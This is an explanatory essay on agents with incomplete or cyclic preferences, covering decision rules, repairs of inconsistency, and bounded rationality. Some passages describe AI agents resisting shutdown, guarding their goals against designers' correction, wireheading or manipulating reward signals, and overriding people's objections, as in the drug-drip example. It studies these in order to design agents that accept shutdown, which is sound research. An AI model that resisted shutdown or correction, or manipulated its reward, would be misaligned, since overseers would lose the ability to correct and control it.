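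Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Both utility functions rank pepperoni above mushroom, so Caprice excludes keeping the mushroom. They swap it for anchovy, and then either keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni. They have avoided the loss without a contract, and they still have a gap in their preferences between anchovy and pepperoni.

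The offers could also come in the reverse order, so that John and David start with pepperoni, may swap it for anchovy, and may then swap the anchovy for mushroom. Under Caprice they will not end with mushroom, because they could have kept the pepperoni. This works like the memory rule that stopped the taxi agent from going round in circles, except that the taxi agent had to refuse a city it preferred to the one it was in. John and David have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so they never have to refuse a pizza they prefer to the one they have.

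Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will come. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy now, and there is a chance c that they will later be offered pepperoni for the anchovy, which they would accept. The swap is worth 3 − c to David and 1 + 2c to John, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. The swap is therefore always better for David, and it is at least as good for John once c reaches 1/2. Caprice requires the swap when c is above 1/2 and allows either choice when c is below it.

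Thornley then posed a dilemma for the idea that an agent would fill its own gaps. An agent that foresees the possible trades can avoid the loss by following Caprice. An agent that does not foresee them never learns that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. A designer or a training process with foresight could still shape a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that filling gaps could help in that case, but only if some traps are more likely than others.

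The agent in his example faces one of two traps, each with a 50% chance. In the first, choosing mushroom ends the game, while choosing anchovy would have led to an offer of pepperoni. In the second, choosing anchovy ends the game, while choosing mushroom would have led to an offer of a better anchovy pizza. An agent that chooses mushroom with probability p is caught with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so a fixed preference between the two toppings does not help. If the first trap has a 60% chance, always choosing anchovy cuts the risk to 40%. An agent that looks ahead is never caught, so its makers would gain more by giving it foresight than by filling its gaps. That may not be possible with every system, though, and Thornley allowed that ordinary training might push a short-sighted agent toward complete preferences.

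### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen set out to prove that gaps in an agent's preferences do not force it into dominated strategies. He builds on Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent that follows the rule first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. If it is indifferent between a remaining option and an eliminated one, it eliminates the remaining one too.

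Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At each decision point the agent may follow any plan that meets two conditions:

1. The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still open to the agent.
2. At no earlier point did the agent strictly prefer another plan that it could then have chosen.

The second condition only decides between plans that the agent now finds equally acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose against its preferences.

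If John and David have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, the first condition rules out keeping the mushroom, because they strictly prefer pepperoni to it. They may plan to end with either anchovy or pepperoni. If they start with pepperoni instead, they may keep it or swap it for anchovy. After that swap, the first condition would let them take mushroom, but the second forbids it because they could have kept the pepperoni.

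Petersen's rule also deals with the three random offers. If David and John prefer one plan to another whenever it gives both of them a higher total, they prefer the randomised contract (210 each) to keeping their vetoes (207 each), so they never adopt the veto plan. They may follow the contract, since no plan gives both of them more, or they may always favour David's ranking (220 for David and 190 for John) or John's (196 for David and 220 for John). The commitment that Wentworth and Lorell recommend is one of the plans already open to them, so they never strictly prefer making it to following Petersen's rule.

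Petersen proves that agents that follow the rule never accept a foreseeable loss or pass up a foreseeable sure gain. The proofs cover agents that plan afresh at every step and agents that reason backward from the last decision. For agents that plan afresh under uncertainty, he assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. All the results assume that the agent's preferences have no cycles containing a strict preference, so they do not apply to the taxi agent.

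Philosophers disagree about what an agent with preference gaps may do under uncertainty. Suppose a coin decides which of two closed boxes gets a mushroom pizza and which gets anchovy, and someone puts an extra dollar in the left box. John and David have a preference gap between the two pizzas, and a dollar does not close it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that they must take the left box, because it offers the same chances of each pizza plus a dollar. A rival principle, Statewise Maximality, permits either box, because however the coin lands, they will not prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. Comparing expected utilities favours the left box, since both utility functions score it higher.

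Judging whole plans can also take much more computation than judging one step at a time. With twenty offers instead of three, there are about a trillion possible sequences. An expected utility maximiser can avoid going through them by using dynamic programming to work out the value of each topping at the last offer, then at the one before, and so on back to the start. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) points out that agents can't use this shortcut under some rules that depart from expected utility. He proposes ways for them to avoid dominated strategies while keeping the computation manageable.

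An easy option for a bounded agent in John and David's position is to pick a weighting of the two utility functions at random, such as half David's and half John's, and maximise the weighted average from then on by dynamic programming. No other plan will give both of them more, so the agent obeys Petersen's rule, but it also acts like an agent with a single utility function.

### Agents that do not resist shutdown

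Thornley wants to use preference gaps to solve the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this problem as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor trigger the shutdown mechanism, and that otherwise pursue their goals well.

Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. He proved that a few ordinary-looking conditions make it hard for the agent to leave the button alone. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises the result, an agent that meets the conditions will prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and will cause shutdown if it thinks it would do better to be off. An agent with complete preferences would have to value a short life and a long one exactly equally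 to leave the button alone, and any small improvement to either would make it prefer that one.

He proposes giving the agent preferences only between lives of the same length. Suppose the agent manages money for its user. It prefers leaving the user with $5 to leaving them with $4 if it is shut down on the first day, and $10 to $9 if it is shut down on the second. It has no preference between a one-day life and a two-day life, whatever the amounts.

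Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of shutdown on the first day and could pay $1 to reduce it to 10%. Paying raises the expected amount from 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $10 = $7.50 to 0.1 × $4 + 0.9 × $9 = $8.50, so an agent that maximises the expected amount would pay to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that his gaps, together with some further conditions, lead an agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths of life. Such an agent would compare $5 with $4 for shutdown on the first day and $10 with $9 for shutdown on the second, and would not pay.

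Thornley suggests training such an agent by lowering its reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. He and his colleagues report that this worked on simple reinforcement learning agents. Those agents are too simple to show whether a system able to modify itself would keep the gaps in its preferences.

The proposal relies on the pattern that Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete. Here $4 and $5 on the first day replace mushroom and pepperoni, and any two-day life replaces anchovy. Wentworth pictured the agent as two parts, one that cares only about what happens if someone presses the button and one that cares only about what happens if nobody does. The two could strike a bargain like John and David's. The agent would then seek shutdown when being off would have unusually good results, and prevent it when staying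 on would.

### What still divides them

Wentworth did not dispute Petersen's proofs. He objected that an agent under Petersen's rule picks one of the permitted plans at the start and then behaves as if it had the complete preferences that fit that plan, so the rule lets it fill all its gaps at once. Someone trying to shut the agent down cares about what it does, and gains nothing from knowing that it might have picked another plan.

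Petersen answered that choosing one option does not create a preference for it. The agent could choose differently if it faced the same choice again, and at the start it would not have paid to change which permitted plan it followed. Thornley gave an example of behaviour that distinguishes choosing from preferring. An agent swaps mushroom pizza for anchovy, swaps back, and then declines an anchovy pizza plus a dollar. An agent that ranked anchovy at least as high as mushroom would have wanted the anchovy and the dollar, but an agent following Caprice may decline them.

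Wentworth's point about a single run holds for the pizza game. If the agent can randomise among its plans, then any plan that no other plan beats for both John and David also maximises some weighted average of their utilities, so one run can't reveal whether the agent has gaps. Petersen's point matters more for shutdown, because Thornley needs the agent to be unwilling to give anything up to change the length of its life, and that depends on what it prefers before it acts. Petersen agreed that permitting several plans isn't enough. An agent that picked a length of life at random and then defended its choice would be as bad as one that always resisted shutdown, and Thornley relies on further conditions to rule it out. When he and Petersen discussed this, Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under his rule combined with all of those conditions.

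Wentworth restated his worry by asking whether the gaps would disappear from agents' behaviour in rich environments, where they have many opportunities to trade. Petersen has a partial answer for agents that come across options they had not conceived of. New decisions among options the agent already knew about do not close any gaps, but new options can close some. If John and David gave up pepperoni for anchovy and then received an unexpected offer of mushroom, they would have to keep the anchovy. Petersen proves that if the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes, at least one option in each class always stays free of this effect. If the classes are lives of different lengths, the agent would keep its gaps between the best life of each length, and those are the gaps Thornley needs. The proof does not cover chance events,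 and for agents that know all their possible decisions in advance, Petersen offers only a conceptual argument.

Even if Petersen is right, an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. An agent usually wants to keep its preferences, because without them it would make choices it now regards as worse. Thornley noted that this does not apply to gaps. If John and David came to prefer pepperoni to anchovy, they would choose pepperoni, which they already find acceptable. Careless filling could reverse a preference they already have, since ranking mushroom above anchovy and anchovy above pepperoni would put mushroom above pepperoni. An agent can avoid this by filling its gaps consistently with its existing preferences. Thornley called the risk that agents will fill their gaps a serious limitation of his proposal. He suggested training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences,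 but said he would not want to rely on this.

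## Which way does a repair go, and does it change what the agent values?

An agent can fill a gap in its preferences without giving up any preference it already has. But no ranking fits every preference in a cycle, so to repair a cycle the agent has to give up at least one of those preferences, and something has to determine which.

### One cycle, three repairs

The taxi agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It can break the cycle by reversing any one of these, and each reversal puts a different city on top:

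| Preference reversed | Ranking that results |
|---|---|
| Berkeley over San Jose | San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley |
| San Jose over San Francisco | San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose |
| San Francisco over Berkeley | Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco |

All three repairs are equally small, so an agent can't choose between them by trying to change as little as possible. An agent with ten separate cycles of this kind has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 smallest repairs, each of which reverses ten of its thirty preferences. If two copies of the agent reversed a different preference from each other in every cycle, they would disagree with each other about twenty preferences, although each would disagree with the original about only ten.

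The agent could drop the weakest preference in each cycle, but it would first need a way to measure strength. Suppose it would pay at most $60 to be in San Francisco instead of Berkeley, $80 to be in San Jose instead of San Francisco, and $70 to be in Berkeley instead of San Jose. Measured in money, the preference for San Francisco over Berkeley is the weakest, and dropping it leaves Berkeley on top. Now suppose it would wait at most three hours, one hour and two hours for the same moves. Measured in waiting time, the preference for San Jose over San Francisco is the weakest, and dropping it leaves San Francisco on top. Lotteries gave a measure of strength for the traveller choosing a holiday, but that method needs a best and a worst option, and a cycle has neither.

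Grace doubts that there is a well-defined "right" way to correct inconsistent preferences. She suspects that how an agent responds to an inconsistency will depend on its design, including what its preferences consist of. They might be comparisons between pairs of options, rules for what to do in each situation, or unreliable feelings about options combined with a few prohibitions. An agent can repair an inconsistency by reversing a comparison only if it stores comparisons.

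### Guarding goals and making them consistent

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He also expected them to protect those functions, since the best way to maximise a utility function is to keep pursuing it rather than another. In his example, an agent that loves books has strong reason to resist an arsonist who wants to change its goal to burning them.

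These two predictions are hard to reconcile for an agent that starts out inconsistent. The book lover can judge a proposed change by whether it would lead to more books, but the taxi agent has no such single standard. It could try to judge each possible ranking by the city where it would end up. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it prefers the ranking that would settle it in San Jose to the one that would settle it in San Francisco. For the same reason, it prefers the San Francisco ranking to the Berkeley one and the Berkeley ranking to the San Jose one, so its preferences among repairs are cyclic too.

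Once the agent adopts one of the rankings, it stops circling. If it ranks San Jose first, it also approves of ranking San Jose first, so it has a reason to protect that ranking. The first repair it happens to consider could therefore become permanent.

The agent's preference for money gives it a little more guidance on which way to repair the loop. If it notices the loop while in Berkeley, the $150 it would lose on a round trip is a reason to rank Berkeley first, but it would have had the same reason to rank San Jose first if it had noticed the loop there.

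Omohundro acknowledges that realistic goals conflict, as when a robot wants to play both chess and checkers and must decide how to weigh them. Any fixed weighting would make the robot consistent, and the one it chooses will shape what it does afterwards.

An agent's wish to protect its existing goals might even prevent a full repair. In the comments on the forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, one commenter expects agents to resolve explicit conflicts over what they care about most, but not to turn themselves into maximisers of a single utility function, because that would go against their existing preferences. Another participant asks whether readers would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function. The main reply is that agents might refuse the pill and still build other systems that are maximisers, as people may be about to do. Consistent agents would then spread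 without any agent repairing itself.

Omohundro names three situations in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

- The function refers to itself. An agent might, for example, want the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, and the best way to achieve that is to rewrite the function. Omohundro thinks few people would want to design such a system.
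- The function takes up a lot of memory, and the agent deletes parts that it expects never to use.
- The agent wants to make a threat believable. It might add a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and show the change to an opponent, who may then decide not to attack. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Schulman.

In all three cases the agent already has a utility function and uses it to judge the change, so none of them covers the taxi agent.

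### Agents that judge changes by their present goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument for guarding goals into a theorem. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent adds up utility over all future steps, giving later steps less weight.

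One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug allows it to replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum, 1, whatever happens. Suppose that it would average 0.6 per move if it played seriously and 0.1 if it no longer cared about chess, and that each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so serious play is worth 6. Whether the agent makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future:

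| Type of agent | Utility function it applies to future moves | Who it assumes will choose those moves | Value if it leaves the function alone | Value if it makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Itself as it is now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Itself as it will be by then | 6 | 1 |

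The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because it still cares about chess and foresees that its future self would play badly.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later switches to will choose equally good actions by that same function, in every situation that actually arises. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent has no reason to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues dropped the requirement of a strict increase, so their result also covers agents that settle ties arbitrarily.

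The theorem assumes a utility function, and the taxi agent doesn't have one. We could construct one as Shah does, by assigning maximum utility to whatever the agent's current policy prescribes, but the theorem would then imply that the agent will keep going around its loop and reject any repair that would stop it. To predict a repair, we would have to decide which of the agent's dispositions count as its real goals, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

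Guarding its goals also has a drawback if the agent starts too early. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who gave it the wrong utility function and want to correct it. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learned more, the agent would want to modify itself to stop learning. An agent that hastily settled a conflict among its goals would defend the result in the same way.

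### Guides for choosing a repair

An agent might look for guidance in its higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. The coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one may wish not to care about sweetness. That wish counts against the preference for three lumps over one, and dropping that preference leaves the ranking one, two, three. The method works if the drinker's wishes agree with one another. But the drinker may also wish to be someone who enjoys small pleasures, and then the higher-order preferences conflict too. It is also unclear why the wish should overrule the taste and not the other way round.

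The parts of an agent could instead bargain, as John and David did over their pizza. On the company board whose majority votes form a cycle, each plan is one member's first choice, another's second and another's last, so a bargain between equals can do no better than give each plan a one-in-three chance.

When an agent's parts are not equal, the outcome depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose one part of Omohundro's robot wants to play chess and another wants to play checkers. If the robot plays nothing when they disagree, a natural bargain is to split its time equally between the games. If it instead carries on as before, playing chess 80% of the time, the chess part won't accept less than that. In that case, bargaining preserves the balance of power the inconsistent agent already had.

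Ngo proposes a different mechanism in *Value systematization*, in which an agent comes to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives answers where they were unclear. He compares this to how general relativity absorbed Newton's mechanics.

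Scientists who simplify their beliefs have to fit the data, but an agent that simplifies its values has only its existing values and goals to fit. Ngo calls the wish to preserve them conservatism. Utilitarians sacrifice much of this conservatism for simplicity, which he thinks is why few people become utilitarians. Agents also differ in what they systematise. People often look for principles behind their moral views but rarely behind their tastes in food, and Ngo expects that AI systems may systematise less than people do.

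Simplicity and conservatism together can still leave a tie. The taxi agent might decide that it really likes cities with large populations, which would put San Jose on top, or that it really likes densely populated cities, which would put San Francisco on top. Both principles are simple, and each fits two of the agent's three preferences, so the agent would give up only one. The choice would also affect its later decisions. Los Angeles has more people than San Francisco but is less densely populated, so the agent would want to move from San Francisco to Los Angeles under the first principle but not under the second.

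Ngo's examples of how an AI's values might change have the same feature. A system that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to value getting a high reward. He thinks the outcome is hard to predict or detect. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that learns to value acquiring resources, and then trains only where money is the only resource, might end up valuing money alone.

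In idealised reflection, the agent asks what it would want with more knowledge and more time to think. Someone has to specify how the reflection would proceed, and the order of the steps can determine the result. Suppose the taxi agent settles its comparisons one at a time and lets each settled comparison bind the later ones. If it settles San Francisco over Berkeley and then San Jose over San Francisco, it must rank San Jose above Berkeley, and San Jose comes out on top. If it settles San Jose over San Francisco and then Berkeley over San Jose, Berkeley comes out on top. The agent gives up whichever comparison it leaves until last. Every step is reasonable, and more time to think doesn't help, because nothing is left to settle after two steps.

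The agent could look for what all the possible orders have in common. That would show which of its preferences survive any reasonable reflection, such as preferring more money to less in a given city. But the three cities would remain tied, because each comes out on top in two of the six orders.

### Goals that no longer fit the world

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences may also have to reinterpret them when it corrects its beliefs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to parts of their model of the world, or ontology. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, which may not refer to atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis,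 which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

De Blanc rejects one way out, which is to define the goal by what the agent senses, such as a reward signal. This would avoid the problem because the set of possible sensations doesn't change when the model does. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A signal only stands in for that, and the agent could manipulate it.

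De Blanc's own method translates the goal. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost cell. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc looks for a mapping from the new cells to the old ones, and another back, so that either model can predict as accurately as possible what would happen in the other. A computer starts with random values for both mappings and improves them step by step.

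In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, and the middle cell corresponded to each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore gives the new right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, which is what most people would expect. De Blanc admits there is also a less plausible argument for valuing the cell next to the end instead, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

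Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to be in the third cell from the left, which was also the second from the right, those two descriptions would now refer to different cells. De Blanc's mapping gives the second cell from the right a utility of 1 and the third from the left about 0.5. The agent would go to the second cell from the right, although its old goal gave it no reason to count from the right.

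De Blanc describes his method as improvised. It applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. Some goals may also have no counterpart in the agent's new model. For example, an agent might want as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then conclude that heaven doesn't exist. Such an agent can't keep its goal just by protecting its utility function, because the function refers to something that isn't in the new model. So almost any goal gives an agent reason to improve its beliefs, but doing so may require a choice about its values that the old values don't settle.

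### Where repair might lead

Grace expects most repaired agents to resemble their former selves but to be less conflicted. In her example, an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After a repair, it will more probably value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than start wanting red squares or a ride on a dolphin. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and the taxi agent is consistent with it, since its three tied repairs all rank the same cities and keep two of its three preferences. The hypothesis is less reassuring if the conflict is over something important, since an agent that wavers between obeying people and gathering resources could resemble its former self whichever it settled on.

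She also describes a case in which the pressure to change comes only from the agent's owner. The agent consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If its owner wouldn't trade thirteen blue balls for a red one, and the agent trades fifteen because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have lost something.

Loosemore (2014) is more optimistic. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* considers an AI whose makers tell it to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a drug drip and carries on when they object. Loosemore argues that such an AI must treat its own conclusions as beyond question, even though it knows its reasoning can go wrong. He thinks an intelligent system would notice this contradiction in its design and remove it. He expects it to rebuild itself as a system that weighs many weak constraints together, as he believes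 human minds do, and to protect the code that checks its plans against its makers' intentions.

The contradiction Loosemore identifies is in the AI's confidence in its own reasoning, and the AI could remove it without changing its goal. It could admit that it might be wrong about what drugs do, run more tests, and still want to maximise happiness as its code defines it. Knowing that its makers meant something else would be a reason to change course only if it already cared what they meant. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues use the term, would accept Loosemore's redesign only if that served its present goal.

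Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, extend Omohundro's case of the believable threat. They argue that an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if three conditions hold:

1. It expects to do better by its old function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
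3. Those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

For example, suppose an AI wants to promise Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, the AI has no reason to give her the reward, and Alice can foresee this. If the AI visibly changes itself so that it hates breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and both may gain. Similarly, suppose two agents get $100 only if they agree on how to split it. If one makes itself hate receiving less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. If both make this change, neither gets anything.

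This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Alice breaks that assumption by responding to the change.

Each change to an agent's values can be an improvement by the values it holds at the time, and the series can still lead to an outcome that is terrible by its original values. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that only wants paperclips and another that only wants thumbtacks. To form a binding alliance, both change their utility functions to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. Suppose this raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 120. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If war would leave 40 of each, and submission would lead to 200 thumbtacks and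 no paperclips, their new utility functions give war a value of 40 and submission a value of 100. They submit, so the agent that originally wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them.

The agent could have avoided this by including in its first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original utility function. Under that rule, it would have chosen war and kept 40 paperclips. But its allies would have less reason to trust it if its earlier goals gave it an easy way to undo its commitments.

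How far such changes go depends on the other agents an agent faces. An agent far more powerful than any other has little reason to change its goals to suit others. Miller and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which many equally advanced agents compete for scarce resources and each gains resources by devoting more of its utility function to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy. If falling slightly behind is fatal, the survivors will have given up almost everything else they cared about, unless they can agree on a limit and detect cheating. Most would probably still keep a small weight on their original goals, since an agent that foresaw this could have made keeping that weight a condition of its earlier changes.

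## Can an inconsistent agent do better than a consistent one?

The case for repair assumes that an agent that uses resources to become consistent will then do at least as well as before, by its own standards. Economists, psychologists and biologists have each described situations where an agent would do worse if it made its choices consistent, no matter how few resources the repair took.

### Many decisions and little time

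When an investor picks among dozens of assets, the value of each depends on which others the investor holds. Economists call it narrow choice bracketing when someone makes each decision as if it were the only one. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68–78% of experimental subjects as narrow bracketers and 6–13% as people who consider their decisions together.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves that narrow bracketing, which means making each decision separately, may be the only way for a bounded agent to be consistent. His agent faces menus that combine many decisions, and it must maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function in polynomial time. Camara first assumes that the decisions are interchangeable, as they are for an investor who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, every such agent chooses as a narrow bracketer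 would, and its utility function is a sum with one term for each decision. An investor who cares only about total income must then be risk neutral, because only a linear function of the total can be written as such a sum.

If the decisions are not interchangeable, the agent has slightly more freedom. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat. For each possible location, they can plan the two purchases separately, and then they can choose the location. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and it works only if few of the decisions depend on one another.

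A small version of one of his constructions shows how bracketing can leave an agent worse off. An agent passes nine counters, numbered 1 to 9, and takes one of two free tickets at each. A single draw then picks a number from 1 to 11, all equally likely. Each red ticket pays $1 if the number is 10 or 11, and each blue ticket pays $1 if the number matches its counter's. The agent's utility is the square root of its total winnings, so it prefers a likely small win to an unlikely large one.

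A narrow bracketer takes nine red tickets, since each is twice as likely to win as its blue alternative. It wins $9 with probability 2/11, for an expected utility of 3 × 2/11 = 0.55. With one red ticket and eight blue ones, it would win $1 on ten of the eleven numbers, for an expected utility of 0.91.

A simple rule finds this better combination. A greedy agent takes the counters in order and picks whichever ticket adds more to its expected utility given the tickets it already holds, as if no more counters were to come. It takes red at the first counter. At the second, another red ticket would raise its utility from 1 to 1.41 on two numbers, a gain of 0.83, while a blue ticket would raise it from 0 to 1 on one number. It takes blue there and at every later counter. The gap between the two agents widens as counters are added:

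| Counters | Numbers in the draw | Narrow bracketer | Greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 10,002 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The best choice from this menu is obvious, but a consistent agent must maximise the same utility function on every menu, and some menus contain hard problems. Suppose each counter stands for a basic statement, with one ticket for "true" and the other for "false", and each number stands for a rule such as "not A or B". A ticket pays on a number if its answer makes that rule true. An agent that wants to win something on as many numbers as possible must solve the maximum satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

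Camara proves that for many goals, including the square root of total winnings, no agent that is both consistent and always fast can guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable result as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. He calls this conflict a choice trilemma, since an agent can't be fast, consistent and reliably close to the best all at once. The greedy agent is fast and always gets at least half of the best achievable result if utility never falls as winnings rise and returns diminish.

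The greedy agent gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which violates continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson's case was weakest. But Camara's result does not depend on continuity alone. He describes a second rule that computes both the consistent and the greedy choice from the current menu and takes the better one. This rule never does worse than the consistent one and sometimes does better, yet it can pick A over B from one menu and B over A from another. Under the condition for repair, making such an agent consistent would have side effects that could outweigh the savings.

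A flaw of greedy choice is that its outcome can depend on the order of the decisions. Suppose the draw has three numbers. The first counter offers a ticket on 1 and 2 or a ticket on 3, and the second offers a ticket on 1 and 2 or a ticket on 1 alone. If the greedy agent visits them in that order, it takes the ticket on 1 and 2 both times, for an expected utility of 0.94. In the reverse order, it takes the ticket on 1 and 2 and then the ticket on 3, so it wins $1 whichever number is drawn.

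All of this depends on worst cases. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, considers a method that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and settle for a worse choice if it has no answer by then. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but says the agent is no longer consistent, because the axioms require the best choice every time. He concludes that economists need other definitions of rationality.

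### Noise in the comparison

The second case concerns errors inside the agent. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) model a chooser that compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running score for each. On every attribute, the chooser reduces the weaker option's value by a fraction w before adding it to the score, which they call selective integration. If w is 0, the chooser counts both values in full.

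Suppose the taxi agent rates the three cities from 1 to 3 on three equally important attributes:

| City | Quiet | Jobs | Restaurants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Berkeley | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| San Jose | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

An agent that counts every attribute equally is indifferent among the cities. With w = 0.5, San Francisco scores 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5 against Berkeley because it is weaker only on quiet, while Berkeley scores 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. By the same arithmetic, San Jose beats San Francisco by 5.5 to 4.5, and Berkeley beats San Jose by the same margin. This is the taxi agent's cycle, and it arises because each city beats one of the others on two of the three attributes.

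The rule can also pick the worse option. If Berkeley scored 3.5 for quiet, its total of 6.5 would be the highest, but the agent would still prefer San Francisco by 5.5 to 5.

Selective integration helps when noise enters late, after the chooser has compared the values. The better option usually wins on more attributes, so reducing the losers' values tends to widen its lead, and a wide lead is harder for noise to overturn. In the following example, the better option always has a total of 13 and the worse one a total of 12:

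| How often | Better option | Worse option | Lead at w = 0 | Lead at w = 0.1 | Lead at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 choices in 10 | 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 choices in 10 | 6, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |

Now add a random error to the final lead, drawn from a normal distribution. The share of correct choices is:

| Standard deviation of the error | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 |
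|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 84% | 89% | 83% |
| 3 | 63% | 67% | 78% |

Tsetsos and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Equal weighting was best when there was no late noise, and the best value of w rose as late noise grew. Noise in the original values pushed the best w back toward zero.

Tsetsos and colleagues tested the model on 93 people. In the first experiment, 28 participants watched two streams of nine bars and chose the stream with the higher average, with a cash bonus for accuracy. In some trials the two streams had equal averages, and the streams formed a cycle like the one among the cities. In 61–63% of these trials, participants chose the stream that had the taller bar more often. Showing the bars more slowly did not remove the effect, and showing more bars strengthened it, so haste and lack of information are poor explanations. In the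 last experiment, 11 of 21 people made choices with a statistically significant cycle, although only three did by a stricter test that the researchers consider unsuitable for their design.

People with more late noise also discounted the weaker values more, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81 across the four experiments. When Tsetsos and colleagues fitted the model to simulated choosers with no such link, they found no correlation, so their fitting method probably didn't create the one they found in people. This is good evidence that people weigh values selectively and moderate evidence that they do so to counter noise. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because the experiments did not change anyone's internal noise and the gain in accuracy comes from the simulations.

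The argument also assumes a limit on the chooser's hardware. Multiplying both options' values by ten before noise is added would widen every difference between them without favouring either. With an error of 3, that would raise accuracy in the example from 63% to over 99%. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough boost to both inputs could beat selective integration, but they assume that it would take more energy than brains can supply.

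### Foraging animals

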